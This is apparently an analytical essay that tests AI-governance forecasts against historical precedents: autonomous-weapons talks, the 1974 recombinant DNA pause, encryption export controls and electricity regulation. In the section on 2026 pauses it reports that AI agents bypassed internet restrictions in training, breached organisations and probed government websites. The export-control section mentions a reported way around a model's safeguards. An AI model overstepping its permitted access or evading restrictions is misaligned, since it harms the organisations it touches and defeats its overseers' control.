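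Campaigners say the main achievement of the cluster munitions treaty is a stigma that reaches beyond its members. Israel, which hadn't joined, seemed to support this claim in 2020 when it announced that its last known manufacturer had stopped making the weapons. Mines Action Canada reports that Israel has since resumed production under a three-year contract with the US Defense Department. In March 2025 Lithuania, which borders Russian territory, became the first country to leave the treaty, despite condemnation from at least 47 countries. The stigma seems to have been weakest where governments thought they might need the weapons.

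This record implies that a breakaway treaty on AI could gain around a hundred members within two decades and change their behavior, while the leading military powers continue as before. Members that supplied parts to those powers or bought weapons from them might still have some influence.

Such a treaty also wouldn't solve the problem that Wan and colleagues warn about, because the cluster munitions convention has no inspectors either. Its members report on themselves, as BWC members do. Campaigners can still monitor it fairly well, because the weapons leave bomblets on the ground. An autonomous weapon leaves no such evidence, since a drone's wreckage may look the same whether or not a person approved the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information already often doesn't show how much humans were involved in a particular attack.

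### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. At the convention's 2021 review conference, Russia, the United States and others opposed negotiating a treaty, and members agreed only to let an expert group continue its work.

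By the next review conference, in November 2026, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be legally binding. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposals had already become less ambitious. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian diplomat who was to chair the relevant committee then suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 countries voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

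The conference produced less than any of this. It ended early on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) attributes this wording to Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate". Løvold works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also reports that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. Around 100 countries had backed binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed.

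Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the way to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts are to recommend whether the result should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference hadn't given a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument (ICRC, 2026).

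Wan and colleagues were right to expect resistance from powerful states, but they overstate the parallel with 2001. The United States blocked the biological protocol, whereas Russia was the main obstacle in Geneva. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, relaying the Guardian, reports that American delegates looked for a compromise and that China was among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol. A forecast that treats the major powers as one bloc would miss this difference, which could matter if the American position changes.

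The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have so far also produced a weaker outcome than the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The BWC binds its members, though nobody checks their compliance, while the governments in Geneva haven't agreed that any new rules will be binding. Wan and colleagues offer voluntary reporting under a binding treaty as a warning, but even that would be an improvement on the position in November 2026.

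The consensus rule only partly explains why the CCW hasn't banned autonomous weapons. Governments also negotiated the BWC and the CWC by consensus, and succeeded because the leading military powers wanted a ban or could accept one. Moving the negotiations out of the CCW would remove Russia's veto over the text but wouldn't give Russia a reason to sign. Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reports diplomats' objection that a ban would be of little use without the countries developing the weapons.

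Disappointment at CCW review conferences led to separate treaties on landmines after the 1996 conference and on cluster munitions after the 2006 one. Governments agreed each text within about a year and a half. No such treaty on autonomous weapons followed the failure in 2021. One reason may be that landmines and cluster bombs are recognisable objects with many known victims, while autonomy is a function that an army can add to an existing weapon through software.

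Some observers and former military officers told Reuters that states should now be ready to consider a process outside the UN framework. The two-year mandate makes an immediate break less likely, because it gives hesitant governments a reason to wait. The cluster munitions talks took 15 months from the first meeting in Oslo to the adoption of the text in Dublin. If supporters of a treaty wait until the mandate expires and start their own talks in early 2029, they would have a treaty in mid-2030 at the same pace, probably without Russia.

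## The recombinant DNA moratorium and voluntary pauses in AI

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop some recombinant DNA experiments. The experiments hadn't harmed anyone, and no law required a halt. Scientists complied anyway, and unlike a weapons treaty, the pause didn't need governments to agree. People who think AI developers could agree to pause often start with this example.

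### Two kinds of experiment

Recombinant DNA techniques joined genetic material from different organisms. Researchers usually put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, which copied it as it multiplied. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) warned that altered bacteria might spread among people, animals and plants with unpredictable effects. They asked scientists to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. They also asked them to defer linking DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked researchers only to weigh carefully any plans to put other animal DNA into bacteria. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

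Paul Berg of Stanford, who led the group, had already halted one such experiment in his own laboratory. In 1971 his student Janet Mertz planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg and Mertz dropped the plan. Yi shows in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) that their restraint gave an opening to two other Californian scientists, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who worked with DNA that didn't come from tumour viruses. By March 1973, about two years after Berg's laboratory stopped alone, Boyer and Cohen had overtaken it by copying recombined genes in bacteria. They later became the technique's legal inventors.

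The 1974 call avoided this problem by applying to everyone at once. It grew out of a June 1973 conference. Boyer described his results there, and worried colleagues asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge, and Boyer and Cohen signed the letter that followed.

### From Asilomar to federal rules

In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether the work should resume. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes a turning point on the third evening, when lawyers told the scientists about legal liability and the agencies that might regulate them. The scientists became more determined to reach a decision themselves. The next morning they approved a provisional statement with only four or five votes against it. The opponents included James Watson, who had signed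 the call for a pause, and Cohen.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) replaced the seven-month pause with a scale that required containment to match the estimated risk. Minimal-risk work needed little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating, while high-risk work needed airlocks, showers and treated air. Some experiments stayed on hold, including any with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs. The organisers expected to revise the scale as they learned more.

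The day after the conference, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full guidelines, issued in mid-1976, also required some researchers to use bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The NIH funded the vast majority of this research and could withhold support, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, so almost from the start, most researchers who broke the scientists' agreement risked losing their funding.

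The NIH didn't substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reported that nobody had documented a public health hazard from the technology.

### Why the pause held

Berg and Singer say that scientists universally observed the pause. That is probably true of open research, but nobody could check secret work, and the Soviet Union had begun its hidden biological weapons programme the year before.

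It helped that the field was small enough for its leaders to meet in one chapel. Suppose that each laboratory has a 99 percent chance of complying, and that each decides independently. For *n* laboratories,

P(everyone complies) = 0.99ⁿ

This gives 90 percent for ten laboratories but only 37 percent for a hundred. A later pause in another small field also held. In January 2012, after public alarm about two studies, leading researchers on H5N1 bird flu agreed to stop experiments that might help the virus spread between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for a year.

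The 1974 pause was also a small burden. It covered a narrow set of experiments, so most researchers had other work to do. The letter set no expiry date, but the signers asked for an international meeting early the next year, so researchers knew roughly when the question would come up again.

Only a little money was at stake yet. Yi reports that Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods in November 1974, during the pause. This didn't break the pause, because the patent covered work already finished. The research most attractive to drug companies, putting animal genes into bacteria to make substances such as insulin, also fell mostly into the category that scientists only had to weigh carefully before doing.

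Compliance got worse once companies were racing. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and several teams competed to copy the insulin gene. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a gene carrier that the NIH hadn't yet certified. They kept working with the results after discovering the breach but eventually destroyed them. A researcher observing Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech legally avoided the strictest requirements by using artificial genes. A forecaster who looks only at 1974 and 1975 misses these years, when the commercial conditions were closer to those in AI.

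### What Asilomar left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by excluding human genetic engineering and military uses of the technique from discussion. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control research, but they didn't. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists couldn't regulate the field wisely on their own. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Berg and Singer reply that there wasn't time, and that human applications were too speculative in 1975 to be urgent.

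Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls the meeting's reputation as a model of scientific self-regulation "near-mythic". *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, applies a similar criticism to AI and argues that the biologists' self-policing was a small part of a much longer public negotiation. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, a citizens' board met twice a week in the autumn of 1976 to examine the planned research. The following February, the city adopted an ordinance with laboratory inspections that went beyond the NIH rules. The essay concludes that voluntary moratoria have rarely, if ever, been enough.

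This is a good reason to doubt that a pause would replace regulation, but a weaker reason to doubt that a pause would happen. The biologists paused to gain time for a decision, and they succeeded. A forecaster should therefore estimate separately how likely AI developers are to pause and how likely anyone is to use the time to make lasting rules.

Berg had doubts about repeating the exercise. In March 1977, after two years of public controversy and threatened legislation, an interviewer asked whether he regretted speaking out. Distillations, a history of science magazine, quotes him as saying that it had been right at the time, but that he didn't know what he would answer if he had to do it again. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, argued that the model would work less well for later disputes, which were often "beset with economic self-interest" and ethical conflict. At Asilomar,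 nearly everyone had wanted the research to continue, and they preferred to write the rules themselves rather than leave them to others.

### The gene-edited babies of 2018

Biologists tried the same approach when CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, made it feasible to edit human embryos, creating changes that can pass to later generations. *Trust in Science* notes that the steps closely followed those of the 1970s: informal talks, a published call for a ban on certain uses, and then a larger conference. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed.

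In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese investigators said he had raised the money himself and evaded oversight, so public funders had no grant to withdraw. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a global moratorium of fixed length, perhaps five years. Later that year a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

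How badly the restraint failed depends on its purpose. It didn't prevent every birth of an edited baby, because one determined scientist ignored it. But no other scientist announced edited babies over the next several years, so it may have helped keep the practice rare. The same distinction matters for AI. If the danger comes from many companies racing, a pause could still achieve most of its purpose even if one small developer ignored it. If a single reckless project could cause a catastrophe, the 2018 births are a more relevant precedent than scientists' compliance with the 1974 moratorium.

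### Two forecasts for AI

The optimistic forecast from this history is that AI researchers who see a serious danger will agree to stop before it causes harm, and the pessimistic one is that commercial rivalry will prevent them. To test either forecast, we have to distinguish a field whose competitors all stop the same work before anyone has been hurt from a company that pauses after its own incident. Such a company is mainly repairing a fault, and it has reasons to do that whatever its rivals do, such as protecting its customers and avoiding lawsuits.

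The clearest attempt at a pause in advance came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its signers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They cited human germline modification, the kind of editing He Jiankui had done, among the technologies that society had managed to pause. No leading developer announced that it would stop. Google said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini, and Musk launched his own AI company in July.

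The 2023 request had two of the features that helped in 1974: few laboratories could train such systems, and the proposed pause had a definite length. Much more money was at stake, which supports the pessimists. But the 1974 signers were giving up experiments themselves and asking others to join them, whereas most of the 2023 signers didn't run the laboratories they wanted to stop. The 2023 pause would also have been broader, covering the companies' main product. We can't tell from the failure in 2023 which of these differences mattered most.

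Anthropic's change of policy is more direct evidence about rivalry. In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Berg's laboratory had learned in the early 1970s that a group that stops alone can fall behind its rivals, and Anthropic had written a similar concern into its policy. The NIH, however, loosened its rules as evidence accumulated that the experiments were safer than people had feared, while Anthropic's new condition concerned its competitors' progress, which is not evidence about whether its own models are safe.

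### The pauses of August and September 2026

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Training pauses followed in August, so a forecaster might credit either the letter or the attack. The work the companies stopped suggests that their own incidents mattered more than the letter.

On 18 August OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. According to the company's post *Path to Astra*, its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. On 31 August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

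OpenAI paused more work in September. The Press Trust of India traced this pause to an agent that had bypassed internet restrictions during training on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to incidents involving its own agents. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

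These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the pessimistic forecast, that no company in a race will ever stop valuable work. They are much weaker evidence that competitors will stop together. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some activities for reasons specific to their own systems, and neither made its pause depend on the other's. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the hold on its largest run ended.

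The companies' leaders talked about slowing down together. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for admitting outside evaluators, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. But Anthropic took only one of these steps on its own, admitting evaluators, and Altman promised to do the same. Outside evaluators may make a company more careful, but admitting them doesn't require it to give up any lead.

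### An accord without a funder behind it

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Like the 1974 letter, it applies to several competitors at once, so a company that complies has less reason to fear that it is acting alone. However, a company could adopt all of these measures without pausing or delaying any training run.

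The accord also lacks anything like the NIH's grants. In the 1970s, the scientists who agreed to the rules depended on NIH funding, which the agency could cut off. Private investors and customers pay for most of the training at leading AI companies, and the accord has no legal force. If a signatory broke its word, the government would need another way to apply pressure, such as refusing to buy the company's products. A forecaster who expects the accord to work as Asilomar did should be able to say what pressure officials would apply and why they would apply it.

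Amodei later proposed legal speed limits, which suggests that he doesn't expect voluntary promises to be enough, even after his own company and its main rival had paused some of their work. This fits a modified version of the pessimistic forecast, in which some company leaders would accept a slower pace but want a guarantee that their competitors will slow down too.

Given this record, companies are much more likely to make further partial pauses after their own incidents than to pause jointly in advance. The best evidence against this forecast would be a leading developer halting comparable training because of a rival's accident, even though its own systems had shown no similar fault.

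## Encryption export controls and the spread of AI models

While biologists in the 1970s were restricting their own experiments, the US government was trying to restrict mathematicians and computer scientists who worked on encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. Like an AI model's weights, an encryption method is information that anyone who has it can use and pass on. People who doubt that governments can control AI models therefore often cite the American attempt to control encryption.

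### Two decades of restrictions

According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), advanced cryptography in the United States was largely the business of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, until the 1970s. In 1976 two academics, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the idea of public-key cryptography. Each user has two linked keys, a public one that anyone can use to encrypt a message to that user and a private one that decrypts it. This lets strangers exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key.

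NSA officials worried that the technique would spread abroad and make foreign messages harder to read. Vermeer recounts that they tried and failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding the research. The agency also told an engineering society that a symposium on cryptography would violate arms-export rules. The press portrayed this as harassment of scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the agency tried talking to academics instead, and the two sides agreed that some national security review of research was legitimate. Vermeer credits this consensus for the early success of encryption policy.

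The government also classed encryption products as munitions, so companies needed permission to sell strong ones abroad. By the early 1990s they could fairly easily export software with keys of up to 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. Compared with a 40-bit key, the number of guesses needed to break a 56-bit key is larger by a factor of

2⁵⁶ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536

In 1995 a French researcher broke the 40-bit encryption on a message from the Netscape browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and some larger machines. At that rate a 56-bit key would have taken around 1,400 years. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found such a key in less than three days. A fixed limit on key length gave foreign customers less protection every year.

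In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. The chip would have strongly encrypted phone calls, but the government would have held a spare key to use when it had legal authority, an arrangement known as key escrow. Technology companies and civil liberties groups objected, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while disabling the government's access. The administration had abandoned the chip by 1996.

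### How the restrictions ended

By then strong encryption was already circulating. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a free program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so supporters later shipped the source code of a new version to Europe on paper, and volunteers scanned it back into a computer.

The State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a textbook containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code, and a federal judge in Washington dismissed his challenge in 1996. But that year a judge in California held, in a case brought by the graduate student Daniel Bernstein, that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In April 2000 an appeals court agreed in a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to teach foreign students about encryption. The Supreme Court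 never ruled on the question.

The National Research Council published its report in 1996, after a 16-member committee studied the policy for two years at Congress's request. The committee wanted the government to promote the widespread use of cryptography. According to Tech Monitor, it also recommended that the government make products with 56-bit keys easy to export, raise that limit as technology improved, and not push key escrow aggressively. At the end of 1996, the administration moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls on dual-use goods. In January 2000, it lifted most restrictions on retail and open-source encryption software.

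The administration made that last change in 2000, three months before Junger won his appeal, so no final court ruling forced it. The lawsuits added pressure, but online shopping and banking had also given many more companies and customers a reason to want strong encryption. A forecaster who expects judges alone to free AI models from export controls would be overstating the courts' role in the 2000 change.

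### Did the controls fail?

People usually conclude from encryption export controls that controls on software don't work, and market surveys give this some support. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. A foreign government or criminal who wanted strong encryption didn't need an American supplier.

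Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the exercise in 2016 in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* and found that 546 of 865 products were foreign. The foreign total was lower than in 1999, even though the internet had grown enormously. The controls may have sheltered foreign companies from American competition, but very few of the older products were still on the list, so other changes in the market could explain the drop. The counts also don't measure how good the products were or how many people used them.

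The controls probably delayed ordinary users' access to strong encryption. Vermeer concludes that they very likely limited its global spread, although motivated users still obtained it. The controls also slowed its use inside the United States, where it was legal, probably because companies preferred selling one product with weak encryption everywhere to maintaining two versions.

Nobody knows how long export controls delayed the spread of encryption. Public-key cryptography appeared in 1976 and the controls mostly ended in 2000, which sets an upper limit of about 24 years, but for much of that time few people had a computer or a reason to encrypt anything. Adoption was slow even without the controls. Encrypted pages didn't reach about half of all pages loaded by Firefox users until around the start of 2017. Cost and indifference must also account for a good part of the delay before 2000.

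Lost sales are even harder to measure, because nobody records the orders a company would have won under different rules. Vermeer finds some evidence that the controls did significant harm, as American companies lost market share to rivals that faced no such restrictions. The 1996 committee's concern was partly about the future, and it warned that foreign competitors would step in where American vendors couldn't meet demand. American companies still dominated the world software market in 2000, so the controls did not end their lead.

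The harm to security is clearer. Designers had built deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption into common standards, and much of it stayed there after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make modern browsers and websites use this weak encryption, then break it and read the traffic. Vermeer also connects the practice to flaws that researchers found in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard that police and other emergency services use in many countries. TETRA is a European standard, so U.S. rules weren't the only source of the problem.

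Whether the controls failed depends on what they were for. An agency that collects foreign communications in bulk benefits when millions of ordinary people don't encrypt their messages, even if a few careful spies do. If the aim was to keep strong encryption from hostile governments and terrorists, the controls mostly failed. The record suggests that controls on software can slow casual use while making everyone considerably less secure, and that they work worst against the users who worry governments most.

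A control that only makes powerful AI models inconvenient to obtain could therefore help a lot against petty fraud by millions of people. But encryption is a discouraging precedent for stopping one skilled group from designing a pathogen.

### The 2018 forecast

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) suggested that default controls on AI might resemble those governments had applied to cryptography. They noted that both technologies consist of algorithms, run on general-purpose hardware, have many legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. They thought this was a path to avoid, or at least to take very cautiously.

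The suggestion, in an appendix on questions for further research, has no date or probability, and the word "might" makes it nearly impossible to refute. Elsewhere, the report more firmly predicts that governments and developers will impose more and more limits on access to powerful AI, perhaps after a serious attack or scandal. It also says that efforts to stop misuse purely by limiting the spread of AI code are unlikely to succeed fully, since some people wouldn't comply and well-resourced ones could steal the code.

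The main American export controls, introduced in October 2022, were on chips, and for the first few years the United States had no export rule on the models themselves. Brundage and colleagues had noticed this weakness in their comparison. They wrote in the same appendix that developers were increasingly training AI on specialised chips, which makes hardware a more practical target for controls than it was for encryption.

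They also discussed "central access licensing", in which a company keeps its model on its own computers and lets customers use it over the internet, subject to conditions. This turned out to be closer to how many leading companies operate. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic came to sell their best models in roughly this way. They had commercial reasons to do so and did not need an export rule to make them.

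### Controls on models in 2025 and 2026

The Biden administration's rule of January 2025, which would have capped chip imports, also contained the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The controls applied to certain advanced closed-weight models, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*, so companies could still publish open ones. The threshold was 10²⁶ calculations in training. Like the old limits on encryption key length, it was a number officials could check, and they used it as a proxy for how much a product worried them.

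The Trump administration dropped the whole rule in May 2025. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department formally rescinded it, including the controls on weights, in November 2026.

By then the same administration had briefly imposed a much harsher control. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. The method reportedly gave users unrestricted help with finding and exploiting software flaws.

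The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Junger faced the same problem in the 1990s, when the rules treated teaching encryption to a foreign student in Ohio as an export. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the flaw was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the government was worried about. Software companies had made a similar argument about foreign encryption in the 1990s. Their claim was easier to check, because a researcher could count the foreign products, whereas comparing what two AI models can do requires testing both.

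The order went further than the encryption rules by restricting remote use. Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send questions over the internet and get answers back, and Commerce had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way isn't an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that legislators didn't think it already had that authority. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

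On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The same day another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls (Willison, 2026). The controls had lasted 18 days, which was too short for a court to decide whether they were legal.

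In October 2026, China's commerce ministry published draft rules that would require licences to export the weights and other core technology of the most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would be covered if it used at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, had at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or ranked in the world's top ten on any of several measures. According to ChinaTalk, by 20 October no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold, but four had passed the parameter threshold.

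The draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) says the draft would also leave foreigners free to use Chinese models over the internet. Public comments were due by 15 November.

| Control | What it restricted | How long it applied |
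|---|---|---|
| US encryption controls | Exports of strong encryption | Decades, until most ended in 2000 |
| US weights rule, January 2025 | Exports of the weights of advanced closed models | Never enforced |
| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Foreigners' access to two models | 18 days |
| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Exports of leading models' weights and core technology | Registration from 16 October; licences only under a final rule |

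The 2018 suggestion looks better than it did before 2025, though governments got here differently and not always for the same reasons. With encryption, the NSA wanted to keep reading foreign messages. ChinaTalk thinks the Chinese controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, and the American order responded to a particular security scare.

The suggestion also gives no indication that the American controls on models would be so much shorter-lived than those on encryption. One likely reason for the difference is that encryption was a government technology before it was a commercial one, so the restrictions were in place before a large industry existed to oppose them. AI companies, by contrast, already had hundreds of millions of users when the government tried to restrict their models. This is a reason to expect further American restrictions on widely used models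 to be brief or narrow unless Congress passes a law. Restrictions on a model before its release should be easier to sustain, because fewer customers depend on it.

Any lasting American licensing system for weights could also be challenged on free-speech grounds, as encryption controls were. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. Programmers write and read source code, whereas weights are billions of numbers produced by training, so the Bernstein ruling may not apply to them. Chinese companies are unlikely to have a comparable way to challenge their government, so forecasters shouldn't assume from the American encryption cases that Chinese controls will end the same way.

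### What a four-month delay would be worth

Controls on the weights of closed models are useful only until someone publishes an open model that is about as good. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged the best models by about four months. If that estimate applied to the models covered by the 2025 rule, even perfect enforcement would have kept each model's capabilities out of general circulation for only about four months. Regulators would also have to protect every new model to get the same delay again, whereas the encryption methods of the 1970s remained useful for decades.

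A few months can still matter if people use them to prepare. Suppose that defenders start work as soon as a leading model appears and need *D* months to protect themselves against what it can do, while attackers have to wait *L* months for an open model that can do the same. The period in which attackers have the advantage is

exposure = *D* − *L*, or zero if *L* is larger than *D*

If repairing vulnerable software takes six months (an invented figure) and the lag is four months, the exposure lasts two months. A control that added two months to the lag would eliminate the exposure. But if the danger is a new pathogen and the defence takes five years to build, the same control reduces the exposure only from 56 months to 54. Short delays therefore help most against threats that defenders can deal with quickly, such as software flaws.

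This reasoning assumes that defenders have the leading model while attackers don't. For the first two weeks, the order to Anthropic took both models away from defenders too. The later exemption for trusted partners fit the reasoning much better, since it let operators of critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 while keeping it from the public. The four-month estimate is also for models in general. Open models could be closer to the best models, or further behind, in a particular dangerous skill.

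### The hardware that encryption didn't need

Anyone with an ordinary computer could run PGP, and one programmer could write it. The largest AI models are far more demanding. At one byte per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes

2,000 ÷ 80 = 25 chips

and each costs tens of thousands of dollars. Training is harder still. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, a run of 10²⁶ calculations would keep 30,000 of them busy for about three months.

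These costs make AI models easier to control in their early stages than encryption was. In 1999 a government trying to stop strong encryption faced hundreds of products in dozens of countries, while only a few companies can train the largest AI models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can work only at the right points. The Chinese draft would apply at one of these points, before publication, if it covers open releases. The abandoned American rule didn't cover them.

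Hardware is a much weaker barrier once a model has been published. A company or a well-funded criminal group can rent 25 chips, and smaller models need far less hardware. In November 2026 Willison, a programmer, wrote about running a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on his laptop. The largest model in the same Chinese family is almost 90 times bigger. If small models gain the dangerous abilities of today's large ones, the comparison with encryption will become more accurate. Vermeer warns that aggressive controls could then be counterproductive, because governments would have no specialised hardware to restrict and would be setting national security against economic interests, as they did with encryption.

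The Chinese draft could be the best test yet of whether controls on publication work. If Beijing adopts it and regularly refuses licences for open releases, the four-month lag should grow. But developers elsewhere might fill the gap, as foreign encryption companies did in the 1990s, and Shivam reports that Nvidia is already working with AI developers to expand access to open models. If the lag stayed at about four months even though Chinese companies published much less, it would be hard to argue that one country's controls can slow the spread of AI models by much.

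## Electricity, the internet and general-purpose regulation

Strong encryption became hard to restrict partly because banks, shops and ordinary internet users came to depend on it. One school of forecasters expects the same to happen with AI on a much larger scale. They think AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and that comparing it to a weapon leads to bad predictions. They expect AI to spread over decades while existing regulators deal with its uses one industry at a time.

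The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity as normal too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They describe what they see as the median outcome and give no probabilities. They also leave out military AI, so their forecasts have little bearing on the autonomous weapons under discussion in Geneva.

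### Electricity spread slowly and got its rules piecemeal

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. According to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, electricity took around four decades to reach 70 percent of American households. In the mid-1930s, most city homes had electricity, but only about one farm in ten did.

Factories took just as long to benefit from electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the economic historian Paul David, who found that it had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's station opened. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also meant reorganising the work and changing how they hired and trained people.

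Private groups, cities, states and the federal government each made some of the rules for electricity. Fire insurers, who paid for the damage when wiring failed, backed a testing laboratory in 1894. In 1897, insurers, engineers and builders agreed on a national wiring code, which cities and states later wrote into law. New York and Wisconsin created commissions to regulate power companies in 1907, and the federal government began regulating wholesale power sales between states in 1935.

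Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI rules to develop in a similar way, and point to regulators who have already adapted. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices whether or not they contain AI. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, financial regulators introduced new circuit breakers to halt trading. The self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo largely because it lost its licence.

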